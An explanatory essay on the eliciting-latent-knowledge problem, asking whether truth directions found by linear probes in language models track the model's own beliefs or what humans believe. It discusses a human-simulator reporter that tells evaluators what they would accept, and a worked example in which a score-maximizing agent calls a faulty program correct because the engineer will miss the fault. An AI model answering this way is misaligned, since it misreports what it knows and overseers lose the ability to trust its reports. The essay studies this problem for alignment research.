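# Do language models' internal truth representations reveal what the model knows, or only what humans believe?

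## What is the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, and what would a truth direction contribute?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a machine-learning model to report what it knows, even when humans cannot check the answer. Latent knowledge is information that a model holds internally but does not reliably report in its outputs. Christiano, Cotra and Xu of the Alignment Research Center named the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021).

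Language models are an obvious place to look for such knowledge because they learn to predict text, and the likely continuation is not always the true one. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a blogger's introduction to the subject, gives the hypothetical example of a model that is asked what happens when you break a mirror. It answers that you get seven years of bad luck, but when asked whether that is really true, it calls the claim a superstition. Both answers fit the way people write, but only the second is true.

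Interpretability researchers have found that true and false statements tend to separate along a single direction, called a truth direction, in the numbers a language model computes internally. If this direction tracks what the model itself takes to be true, a very simple classifier could solve a large part of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. But if it tracks what people believe, the classifier would fail where people are mistaken, which is where it is needed.

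### The vault

Christiano and colleagues explain the problem through an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. It has far too many sensors and moving parts for the owner to operate, so the owner builds an AI to run them and watches the room through a camera. The AI is built around a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor and carries out one whose predicted footage people would rate as good.

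Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake or interfere with the camera. In the version on Astral Codex Ten, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. The raters see a diamond on a pedestal and approve, so their ratings don't steer the search procedure toward a safe diamond over a taped photograph.

Christiano and colleagues give informal signs that a model knows something, rather than a formal definition of knowledge. The main sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks a fact, and that the model predicts better because of this tracking. The predictor in the diamond example predicted the footage correctly, which it could hardly have done without working out that the camera would stop showing the room. By that standard, the predictor knows about the theft even though the human watching the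 screen does not.

The owner could install more cameras, including some to watch the other cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but not good enough, because it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated plan and it commits the owner to an arms race with their own security system. They would prefer to ask the predictor whether the diamond is still there.

### Two reporters with the same marks

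The predictor outputs footage and cannot answer questions, so it needs a reporter, which is whatever turns a model's internal state into answers. In the vault example, the reporter is a second output attached to the predictor, with access to everything the predictor has computed. A language model can already answer in sentences, but asking it directly may not be enough. As *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* points out, a model asked about its beliefs only has to produce an answer that suits its training, and that answer need not reflect its internal state.

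Training the reporter is difficult because people do not know the correct answers for the hard cases. They can supply correct answers for easy cases, where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. The natural plan is to train the reporter on easy cases and rely on it for hard ones, which researchers call easy-to-hard generalization.

Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct reporter, which the ELK report calls the direct translator, gives the answer that is true according to the predictor's internal model. Suppose that model tracks what is at every point in space, while a human thinks in terms such as "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct reporter finds the diamond among those points and gives the human term for its location. The other reporter, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted footage.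 It works out what a person who saw them would conclude and gives that as its answer.

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of proposed solutions, includes an example where the two differ. A robber puts a screen in front of the camera, showing a film of the undisturbed room, and gets faster with each attempt. The first takes a second. By the tenth, the robber puts the screen up between one camera frame and the next. Here are four sample questions, the last two about this robber.

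| What happens in the vault | Question | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Is the diamond still on the pedestal? | Yes | Yes |
| A robber carries the diamond off in full view | Is the diamond still on the pedestal? | No | No |
| A robber takes a full second to put up the screen | Does the camera show what is really happening? | No | No |
| A robber puts up the screen between two frames and takes the diamond | Is the diamond still on the pedestal? | No | Yes |

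People can label the first three rows correctly, and on those rows the two reporters give the same answers. Training measures a reporter by its errors on labelled examples, so these labels don't determine which reporter it will produce. Adding the fourth row would favour the human simulator, because people would label it "Yes" and training would count the direct reporter's correct answer as an error. Any other human mistake in the training answers would have the same effect.

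*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turns this reasoning into theorems. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern that a system can learn, every fully capable system the training produces simulates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that does not favour any one of the equally capable systems may produce the simulator. This second result means that such training cannot guarantee avoiding the simulator, but it does not show that the simulator is the likely outcome. It also applies only where the training judges systems by their behaviour, so a method that examines the model's internals might provide a way to choose between equally capable systems.

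The Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to this problem in early 2022. It received 197 proposals, awarded $274,000, and published a counterexample to each of the main families of ideas. Most of these ideas concerned how to train or penalise a reporter, without specifying its form. With a truth direction, the reporter could be so simple that it can do very little computation of its own.

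### Activations, probes and contrast pairs

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model examined in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers, and each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers usually take the list for the last token, often the full stop, because the model has processed the whole statement only at that point.

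A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. To find the weights, a researcher collects statements already known to be true or false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses true statements like "The Spanish word 'imaginar' means 'to imagine'" and false ones like "The city of Baghdad is in China". One of the paper's methods is to average the activations over the true statements and subtract the average over the false ones. The resulting list of weights is a direction in the space of activations, and it is a truth direction if true and false statements separate along it.

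This toy example uses invented numbers and three activations instead of 4,096. Suppose the weights are 2, −1 and 0.5, and each activation is measured relative to its average over the training statements, which is standard practice. The probe converts the weighted sum *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Statement | Activations | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
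| The city of Paris is in France. | 0.5, −0.3, 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4 | 0.80 |
| The city of Baghdad is in China. | −0.4, 0.1, 0.0 | −0.8 − 0.1 + 0.0 = −0.9 | 0.29 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies the first statement as true and the second as false. The probe's weights, whether three or 4,096, contain no geography, so the activations must already contain whatever separates Paris from Baghdad. For the same reason, a linear probe can act as a human simulator only if the model has already computed what humans believe and stored it in a form that a weighted sum can pick up.

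A probe can score well without having found truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that any probe's score should be compared with what could be achieved from the wording of the input alone, without a model. Even a probe that beats this baseline may have found something other than truth in the activations. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities, the probes from some early layers were nearly perfect on statements of that kind but almost always wrong when "not" was added to the same statements. Probes from the middle layers did not have this problem. They also found that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model is recalling facts, and become unreliable when it has to compute and keep intermediate results, for instance to check that exactly two of five listed cities are in Germany.

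Some probing methods complete the same question once with "yes" and once with "no", then compare the model's activations on the two texts, which are called a contrast pair. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) gives the sample question "Are cats mammals?" The two completed texts differ in their last word and in whether they are true. To remove the first difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activations of all the "yes" texts from those of each "yes" text, and do the same for the "no" texts. Most of the remaining difference within a pair should then come from one text being true and the other false. If a probe gives the "yes" text 0.80 and the "no" text 0.29, the combined score for "yes" is the average of 0.80 and 1 − 0.29, or about 0.76.

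They built contrast pairs into contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) still used contrast pairs for all their linear probes in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

### What is true, what the model believes and what people believe

The word "truth" in "truth direction" can mean at least three things, which Friedl and colleagues distinguish by how a system answers questions. A system answers truthfully if it states what is the case, honestly if it states what is most probable according to its own picture of the world, and as a human simulator if it states what the person asking believes.

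An honest answer can be false. Astronomers calculated Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found the planet with a telescope, one degree from where they had predicted. A system that had made the same calculation and reported the result would have been honest but slightly wrong. The goal of ELK is to get honest answers, since no method can extract knowledge that a model does not have. If a system is capable enough and has enough information, its honest answers will also be true.

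The statement "The city of Paris is in France" is true, and both people and competent models believe it. If a program has a subtle fault that the model has detected and the engineer checking it has missed, the statement "This program is correct" is false and the model takes it to be false, but the engineer believes it. A probe that tracks the model's belief would give that statement a low score, while a probe that tracks human belief would give it a high score.

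Statements on which truth and human belief differ are rare in the datasets that researchers use to find truth directions, because somebody has to label them. Marks and Tegmark deliberately chose simple, uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that their work therefore cannot distinguish truth from what is "commonly believed". They could rule out another explanation, that the direction merely tracks probable text. For LLaMA-2-70B, the most probable country to follow "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false, and truth and probability were negatively correlated (−0.63) across their negated city statements. But negation does not separate truth from human belief, because people believe that Paris is in France however the sentence is phrased. Internal features that track truth and those that track human belief are both "truth-like", meaning that they behave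 like truth on ordinary statements.

### The two rival claims

The first claim is that the direction reflects the model's own belief. To predict text well, a model has to represent how things are, and whether a statement fits that representation helps predict what comes next. A capable model would therefore work out whether statements are true as a by-product of prediction, without being rewarded for reporting it, and would do so even for statements that people cannot settle. If it encodes the result in the same simple way for all statements, a probe fitted to statements about cities would also work on those that people cannot settle. Researchers could then use the probe as a direct reporter, which would only require computing a weighted sum of the model's activations.

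The rival claim is that the direction is a human-belief feature, meaning that it tracks what people believe. Language models learn to predict text written by people, including their mistakes. An estimate of what writers believe helps with this prediction, but a model may have little use for a separate record of where they are wrong. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) similarly describes the "truth" that models encode as consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. On this view, a truth probe is a human simulator. It would pass every test that people can mark but fail on the questions that ELK is about, and its scores would not reveal the failure. Some people go further and argue that a model that has only learned to predict human text has no beliefs of its own for a probe to find.

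## Why would a model work out whether a statement is true when nothing rewards it for saying so?

In pretraining, a language model learns from a huge body of text, and its score depends only on the probability it gives to each next token. If the model also computes whether the text is true, that computation must either improve its predictions or be a by-product of something else that does. This is called incidental truth computation.

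### True statements come in runs

Collin Burns, first author of the paper that introduced contrast-consistent search, argued in 2022 that truth is useful for prediction. True text tends to be followed by more true text, so a model can better predict what comes next if it has worked out whether the text so far is true. Burns compared this with sentiment. A reviewer who opens with a complaint will probably keep complaining, so a model that has detected the reviewer's mood can better predict the next sentence.

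Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly, the next character) in 82 million Amazon product reviews, without telling it which reviews were favourable. One of its 4,096 units still tracked sentiment, and a threshold on that unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.3% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a positive or negative value made the network generate reviews with the matching sentiment.

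Truth is a harder case than sentiment, though. An angry review differs from a happy one in its wording, but "The capital of France is Rome" differs from the true version by only one word. Detecting the error requires knowing the capital of France.

Working out whether one statement in a document is true could help a model predict whether the next one is. Suppose a document is equally likely to come from a reliable source, which gets 90% of its statements right, or a careless one, which gets 50% right. Before the model has read anything, the chance that a statement is true is 0.70. If the first statement is true, the chance that the source is reliable rises to 0.45/0.70 ≈ 0.643, and the chance that the next statement is true rises to 0.643 × 0.9 + 0.357 × 0.5 ≈ 0.757.

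| What the model has read | Chance that the source is reliable | Chance that the next statement is true |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| One true statement | 0.64 | 0.757 |
| One false statement | 0.17 | 0.567 |
| Five true statements | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Information theory measures the remaining uncertainty in bits as H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which gives 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. If a model doesn't work out whether the first statement is true, its uncertainty about the second is H(0.70) = 0.881 bits. If it does, its uncertainty is 0.800 bits in the 70% of cases where the first statement is true and 0.987 bits in the other 30%, an average of 0.856. Working out whether the first statement is true therefore reduces the uncertainty by about 0.025 bits.

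That saving is under 3% of the uncertainty. It grows with more evidence, and a model that knew for certain which source was writing would save 0.147 bits per statement. But this improves the model's word predictions only if it knows the facts. A model that has never learned Churchill's nationality gains nothing from knowing that the next statement about it will be true.

The model in this example has to keep a running estimate of who is writing, which is never given in its input. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, can do this. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) reports that transformers trained on sequences from a process with hidden states store their estimate of the hidden state linearly, meaning that a weighted sum can recover it. Prediction doesn't strictly require that form, because someone had already solved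 one of the tasks perfectly with hand-chosen weights that don't store the estimate linearly.

### A network small enough to take apart

Burns's argument gives a reason for a model to compute whether a statement is true, but no mechanism for doing so. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel and colleagues found one by training a network small enough to inspect weight by weight. They started from the same premise as Burns, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones, which they called the truth co-occurrence hypothesis.

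They looked for support in 2,913 news articles whose annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2.1% of the events had certainly not happened. If these were spread randomly across the articles, two events from the same article would both be ones that had not happened 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high. This support is rather indirect, because an article that reports that a meeting did not take place may be accurate. The figure shows that reports of things not happening cluster within articles, and it supports the claim that errors cluster only by analogy.

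Each training sequence consists of a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "France's capital", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". Each subject has one correct attribute. Both attributes are correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences and random in the rest, so a correct first attribute is strong evidence that the second will be correct too.

A model that has memorised the facts but ignores the first pair can only give the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ, the share of sequences that are true. If it checks the first pair, it can assign all its probability to the correct attribute after a true pair and spread it across the possible attributes after a false one. As the number of possible attributes grows, the resulting reduction in prediction loss approaches H(ρ), which is 1 bit when half the sequences are true and 0.08 bits when 99%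 are.

The network has one attention layer, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In the version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed mathematically, this layer averages over all the tokens so far. Each subject and attribute has one coordinate that marks its presence in the input and another that holds its score as a possible next token.

During training, the layer learns a particular response to each token. For "France", it subtracts France from the input coordinates and raises the score for Paris as the next token. For "Rome", it adds Italy, the subject that Rome belongs to, and lowers the score for Rome. With every strength set to 1 for simplicity, the totals are as follows.

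| Pair | Input coordinates | Votes for the next token |
|---|---|---|
| France, Paris | −France + France = 0 | +Paris − Paris = 0 |
| France, Rome | −France + Italy | +Paris − Rome |

All the terms cancel for the true pair, but four remain for the false pair. A linear probe cannot use this difference yet, because the vectors for France–Paris and Italy–Rome add up to the same total as those for France–Rome and Italy–Paris, so no weighted sum can score both true pairs above both false ones. But the remaining terms make the false vectors longer, and the network's next step, layer normalisation, divides every vector by its length.

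The vector at the second token contains the token itself and a marker for its position, each of size 1, plus half of each leftover term, because the layer averages over two tokens. A true pair has no leftover terms and a false pair has four, so the squared length is 2 for a true pair and 2 + 4 × ¼ = 3 for a false one. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, which makes the position marker 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 for every true pair and 1/√3 ≈ 0.58 for every false pair. A probe that reads only the marker can then separate true pairs from false ones perfectly. The truth direction in this network is therefore the position marker, which carried no information about truth before normalisation.

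The same division adjusts the network's confidence in its next prediction. After a true pair, the score for "British" is large and no other score is close to it. After a false pair, the score for "British" shrinks until it equals the leftover score for Paris, so the network splits its probability between the two.

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained every part of the network, including the attention, using 512 subjects and 99% true sequences. The network memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and at that point it predicted the correct second attribute with near certainty even when the first was false. The linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million sequences, and the network began to lower its confidence after false pairs at about the same time. This order makes sense because the network has to memorise the correct capital before it can compare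 "Rome" with it.

With 99.9% true sequences the separation appeared later, and with 100% it never appeared. The usefulness argument predicts this, because detecting falsehoods doesn't help a model that never encounters any. However, the simpler network with fixed averaging did develop the separation on 100% true sequences. It could not learn to ignore the first pair, and the cancellation was a by-product of how it stored its facts. So even in a network this small, a truth direction can arise for reasons other than usefulness.

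### Signs of the same process in pretrained models

The mechanism might not carry over to large models, which have many layers and learn from ordinary prose. As an intermediate step, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a dataset of simple factual statements, pairing true sentences with true ones and false with false. The models again learned the facts first and separated true from false later. But each model learned only one kind of fact, such as which language a person speaks, so this experiment doesn't explain why one direction would separate true from false across many topics.

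They also tested LLaMA3-8B, a pretrained model, on sentences about the languages people speak. Its probability for the correct answer was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. The model could have been imitating a pattern, so this result alone is weak evidence. They got stronger evidence by finding a truth direction by subtracting averages, as Marks and Tegmark did, and adding a multiple of it to the model's activations. This tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences, so the direction affects what the model predicts.

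They looked for the two phases in Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers released copies saved during training. They measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how well a linear probe classified the preceding sentences as true or false. The probe's score is its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true item above a random false one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | AUROC of the probe |
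|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

The two measures rise together, without the long gap seen in the small network. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this is because a real model is continually trained on new facts. They found no evidence that layer normalisation creates the separation in Pythia, where the separation builds up gradually over many layers. The small network shows that learning to predict can produce a truth direction, but large models probably produce theirs in some other way.

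Progress may not be steady either. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took copies of OLMo3, another open model, saved at different points in pretraining. They gave each copy a list of obvious truths and falsehoods with their labels, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan" (false), then tested it on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. Throughout pretraining, the model switched back and forth between answering by what is true and by what sounds true, while its scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. Wen and colleagues think that general mechanisms compete with shallow ones for limited capacity. They tested answers rather than activations, so a truth direction might have survived while the model stopped relying on it. Still, a model that has learned a useful feature evidently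 does not always keep relying on it.

### Truthful authors

A model might also learn to track truth by learning which kinds of writers tend to be truthful. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) observe that no source is right about everything, but that sources such as the BBC and the *New York Times* share a formal style and many beliefs. A model could group such sources into a truthful "persona", recognise that persona from the context, and continue the text as one of its members would.

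If so, we should be able to partly predict whether an answer will be truthful before the model writes it. Joshi and colleagues gave Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite popular misconceptions. A linear probe on the activations for the question alone predicted whether the answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a measure that balances misses against false alarms) of about 65%. The model had not yet written an answer, so the probe must have used something about the question, probably its style or a false assumption in it.

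Joshi and colleagues also trained Alpaca further on truthful answers to 80% of the questions in TruthfulQA. On the remaining questions, which concern unrelated facts, its rate of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers instead lowered it to 10%. These changes may reflect a switch of persona, since the training questions could hardly have taught the model the answers to the others. But Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the model may instead have learned to say "no", which is often the correct answer in TruthfulQA. On 83 misconceptions from a different benchmark, the truthful training raised the rate only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error.

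Their experiments with invented arithmetic are cleaner. Each operator has a true meaning and a false one. For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 if it truly means addition, or 1 under its false meaning, subtraction. Every equation begins with a token that identifies its author. In one version of the data, two authors nearly always use the true meanings and a third nearly always uses the false ones. In the other, each author is right about some operators and wrong about the rest, with little overlap between authors.

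Joshi and colleagues then tested the model on an author who had been right about three operators and had never used the fourth. When the data contained a truthful group, the model predicted that this author would be right about the fourth operator too. Without such a group, it predicted that the author would be wrong, because the most similar author was wrong about that operator. Both versions of the data included correct answers for every operator, but the second had no truthful group to connect them.

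In the version with a truthful group, probes could read both the true answer (92–100% accuracy) and the false answer (79–96%) from the activations, whichever author the equation named. They were less than 50% accurate for answers to an unrelated operation. The model apparently worked out both answers and then picked the one that matched the author. A model that is about to write a false answer may therefore still represent the true one internally.

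### Which account fits the evidence?

Both accounts assume that, in the training text, the truth of one statement helps predict whether the next is true. A model that learned from text without this pattern, and still developed a truth direction and used it to predict, would be evidence against both. The accounts differ over which cues the model uses. The small network had no authors or styles to learn from, so it could only compare each statement with what it had memorized. Joshi and colleagues allow the model to use any feature that truthful authors share.

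If models compare statements with memory, a truth direction should work for facts that the model has stored and fail for facts that it has not. If models instead judge a statement by its author, a true sentence should get a lower score on a conspiracy site than in an encyclopedia. An unchanged score would count against this second account but would not rule it out, because agreement with known facts could itself be the feature that truthful authors share. In that case, judging the author would also involve comparing statements with memory.

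Both processes may well be at work. The TruthfulQA probe's result cannot have depended on comparing an answer with memory, because there was no answer yet. But probes separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly, even though these statements all follow one template and give no hint of who wrote them. It is hard to see how this would be possible unless the model used stored facts about the cities. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) adds evidence from small language models that stored knowledge matters. The more facts a model could not produce, the worse a single truth axis performed relative to a probe that could use all the activations.

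Wording also affects how well probes can tell true statements from false ones. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, translated them, or rearranged them into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They trained fresh probes on the altered statements, so a lower score means that the activations separate truth from falsehood less well. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less like ordinary training text. This could mean that the model recalls facts only when the wording is familiar, or that it represents every misspelt sentence as the work of a careless author, whether or not the sentence is true. Either way, the result is evidence against a general fact-checker in the model that works on meaning alone.

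### Consistent falsehoods

None of these mechanisms requires the statements on the "true" side to be true. In the small network, the correct attribute is the one that usually accompanies the subject in the training data. If that data had usually paired France with Rome, the same cancellation would have put "France, Rome" on the true side. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept.

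In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested how far prediction by itself favours correct answers. The training text contained every maths problem twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability and all the wrong ones together the rest. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%. When the errors all followed one false rule, it gave the correct solution 49%, showing no preference for it. With a different false rule, the model somewhat favoured the correct solution, so making errors consistent does not always remove the preference for truth. But Krestnikov found nothing in the training objective that reliably favours truth over a falsehood the model can learn to predict.

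These experiments measured which answers the models preferred, not what they represented internally, but they show that prediction rewards a model for picking up regularities in its training text. For most everyday facts, the answer that fits those regularities is also the true one. An estimate of what people believe might capture much the same regularities, and whether any of this extends to questions that no human can answer is a separate question. The mechanisms do establish that training pushes a model to represent some truth-like feature for statements that the training text treats consistently.

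## If truth is encoded simply, does honest reporting become easy?

If a model has already worked out whether a statement is true, an honest reporter has little left to do. The optimistic argument for truth directions starts from here, and it has four premises:

1. The model works out whether statements are true in order to predict text.
2. It stores the result along a single direction in its activations.
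3. When several reporters fit the training answers equally well, learning tends to find the simplest.
4. Reading the direction is simpler than working out what a person would say.

If all four hold, researchers can train a reporter on questions people can answer and expect to get the direct reporter, which would also be honest about questions people cannot answer.

### What makes a reporter simple

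This hope predates the search for truth directions. Christiano considers this kind of easy-to-hard generalization in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post written before the ELK report. It would work if there were a simple way to translate the AI's model of the world into ordinary language, because training might then find that translation.

Christiano and colleagues later explained why honest reporting might be the simpler option in the vault example. The direct reporter only needs to encode how the predictor represents the things people ask about, whereas a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons. Penalising complexity, for example by stopping training early or keeping the weights small, should then favour the direct reporter.

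They also found a way for this to fail. The difficulty of simulating a person depends on how complicated people are, not on the size of the predictor, but translation gets harder as the predictor grows. Suppose someone asks how many people are in a room. This is easy to answer if the predictor represents the world as solid objects, but the translation gets longer and longer if it uses molecules, atoms or fields.

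Their most precise example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 square, and they think in terms of objects that drift, flicker and collide. The direct reporter has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its size grows in proportion to the number of cells. The human simulator only needs the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the simulator is simpler. A reporter can work this way without aiming to please anyone. As *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* points out, it reasons its own way to an answer, much as a person would, because this may be simpler than extracting the answer from the predictor.

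A truth direction would remove this difficulty. Even if the model's picture of the world were complicated, the model would already have done the translation as part of its own processing, and the reporter would only have to find the result.

In his 2022 reply to Burns, Christiano agreed that if a model represents truth linearly, honest answering is much simpler than almost any of the cheating strategies in the ELK report, and extracting the model's beliefs should be relatively easy. He therefore cared less than Burns about whether a method uses labels. Methods with and without labels both depend mostly on the model representing truth simply enough.

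Christiano considered it an open question whether encoding truth simply would make honest reporting easy. A reporter can use everything the model knows to work out which answer will score best. That is the true answer when people can check it, and otherwise whatever answer they would accept. Christiano asked whether "report the truth" is simpler than "minimize loss", and he did not find Burns's arguments on this point very convincing. He was least sure about knowledge that no human shares, which a model has less obvious reason to encode simply.

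Both men gave odds, but on different claims. Burns thought it about 75–80% likely that future language models that know more than people do will either represent whether statements are true or be easy to get to do so, for instance with a suitable prompt or a change in training. This would include statements beyond human knowledge, and the representation would be much like current models' representations of features that correlate with truth on ordinary statements. Most of his probability came from the second possibility, leaving less than 40% for a model that does this without help.

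Christiano put the odds at "better than even" that reporting the truth is simpler than minimizing loss, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns guessed that this might mean about 60%. Neither was estimating the chance that a probe on a current model reads the model's own belief. Burns's figure also leaves out the step of distinguishing that belief from other truth-like features, for which he had separate proposals.

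### The argument in bits

One way to measure a reporter's simplicity is to count the bits needed to specify it. A simplicity prior gives a reporter that needs *k* bits a weight of 2^(−k), so each extra bit halves the weight. Specifying one item from a list of 4,096 takes 12 bits, because 2^12 = 4,096.

Suppose it takes 12 bits to point to the truth direction and 60 to simulate a human from scratch. If both reporters fit the training answers perfectly, the prior favours the honest one by 2^(60−12) = 2^48, or about 280 trillion to one.

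These numbers are invented. A real model of human reasoning would need far more than 60 bits. The 12-bit figure is also low, because it assumes that the truth direction is one of a few thousand features that the model's own structure singles out. Specifying 4,096 separate weights would take 4,096 bits even at one bit each. Training a neural network also doesn't literally count bits. But the example shows that the optimistic argument depends on the difference between the two bit counts.

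Now suppose the model also stores a human-belief feature. A reporter that gives the human answer can then point to this feature instead of simulating a person, which also takes 12 bits.

| Reporter | Cost in bits | Weight compared with the direct reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the truth direction | 12 | 1 |
| Simulates a human from scratch | 60 | 1/2^48 |
| Reads a stored human-belief feature | 12 | 1 |

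The 2^48 advantage is gone. If the human-belief feature were more prominent and took only 10 bits to specify, the prior would favour it by four to one.

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it cannot carry out a person's reasoning. Reporting the truth may be enormously simpler than simulating that reasoning, but this doesn't affect what a linear probe learns. The probe can only read features the model already stores, and simplicity may not determine whether it finds truth or another feature, such as what humans believe.

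Before the ELK report, Christiano described a version of this problem in *A naive alignment strategy*. An AI that already predicts humans can reuse that machinery to answer as they would, but it may have to build something new to put its own thoughts into words. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, he proposed changing the learning process so that honest answering would make up for its own complexity. Knowing how to answer honestly would narrow down the possible models of humans, and each halving of the possibilities would offset one bit of that complexity. He soon wrote that he did not think his modified algorithm had succeeded, though he remained fairly optimistic that some approach would.

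### What a few wrong labels do

Now suppose that people sometimes mislabel the training questions, and that both reporters give each of their answers a probability of 99%. Each label multiplies a reporter's weight by 0.99 if it agrees with the reporter's answer and by 0.01 if it doesn't. Each time people make a mistake that the simulator predicts, the ratio of the simulator's weight to the honest reporter's rises by a factor of 99, or about 6.6 bits.

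The honest reporter starts 48 bits ahead of a simulator built from scratch. It is still ahead after seven such mistakes (46 bits) but not after eight (53 bits). If the simulator can instead read a stored human-belief feature, the honest reporter has no lead, and a single mistake makes the simulator 99 times as likely as the honest reporter.

Random labelling errors are much less harmful. If a tired labeller sometimes presses the wrong button, the simulator can't predict when, so the errors penalize both reporters equally.

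Christiano and colleagues use "margin of error" to mean the number of mistakes the training data can contain before training stops favouring an honest reporter. If training favours honesty when the data are perfect, it will also do so when the mistakes are few enough. For example, if 10,000 examples are enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable. A simple probe that learns from fewer examples could tolerate a higher rate.

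One suggestion for reducing the damage from labelling errors is to penalize an answer only when a person finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative, so that the honest reporter isn't penalized in doubtful cases. Another is to train an AI critic to point out how a labeller might be wrong. These measures help preserve an advantage the honest reporter already has. If the two stored features are equally easy to use, cleaner labels only restore the tie between the honest reporter and one that reports what humans believe.

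### The impossibility theorems

Friedl and colleagues set out to show what training can and cannot guarantee, regardless of the resources the reporters require. They use causal influence diagrams, networks of variables with arrows from causes to effects. Most of the variables describe the world, one is the AI's answer, and one is that answer's score. The arrows into the answer show what the AI can observe.

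In the running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from a report that gives the temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The report does not mention sunshine, but sunshine influences these measurements, so the AI can make an informed guess about it. The developers see only the same report. They cannot reward an answer for matching the actual sunshine, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

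The diagram represents a new situation as a change to the probabilities of some variables. Reports might start coming from a hotter country, or the wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a way of answering to every such change. An agent is robustly capable if its way of answering always earns the highest expected score. For instance, if the score depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent will ignore the jammed gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

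They separate honesty from truthfulness by using one diagram for the real world and another for the agent's picture of it. A football referee who trusts a usually reliable linesman will be honest but wrong when the linesman errs, because the referee lacks information. A referee who overrules a correct call in the mistaken belief that the linesmen have taken bribes is also honest but wrong, in this case because of a false picture of the world.

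In suitable environments, a capable agent with neither problem gives honest answers that are also true, so rewarding true answers would amount to rewarding honest ones. But the evaluator must be able to tell which answers are true.

Their Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make learnable mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if, given what the agent observes, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. Suppose an agent has to say whether a program is correct. It thinks there is a 95% chance that the program contains a subtle fault, and a 90% chance that the engineer marking the answer will miss it. Calling the program correct earns an expected score of 0.9 and calling it faulty earns 0.1, so an agent that maximizes its score will call it correct. More generally, the theorem states that every robustly capable agent will simulate an evaluator who makes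 learnable mistakes.

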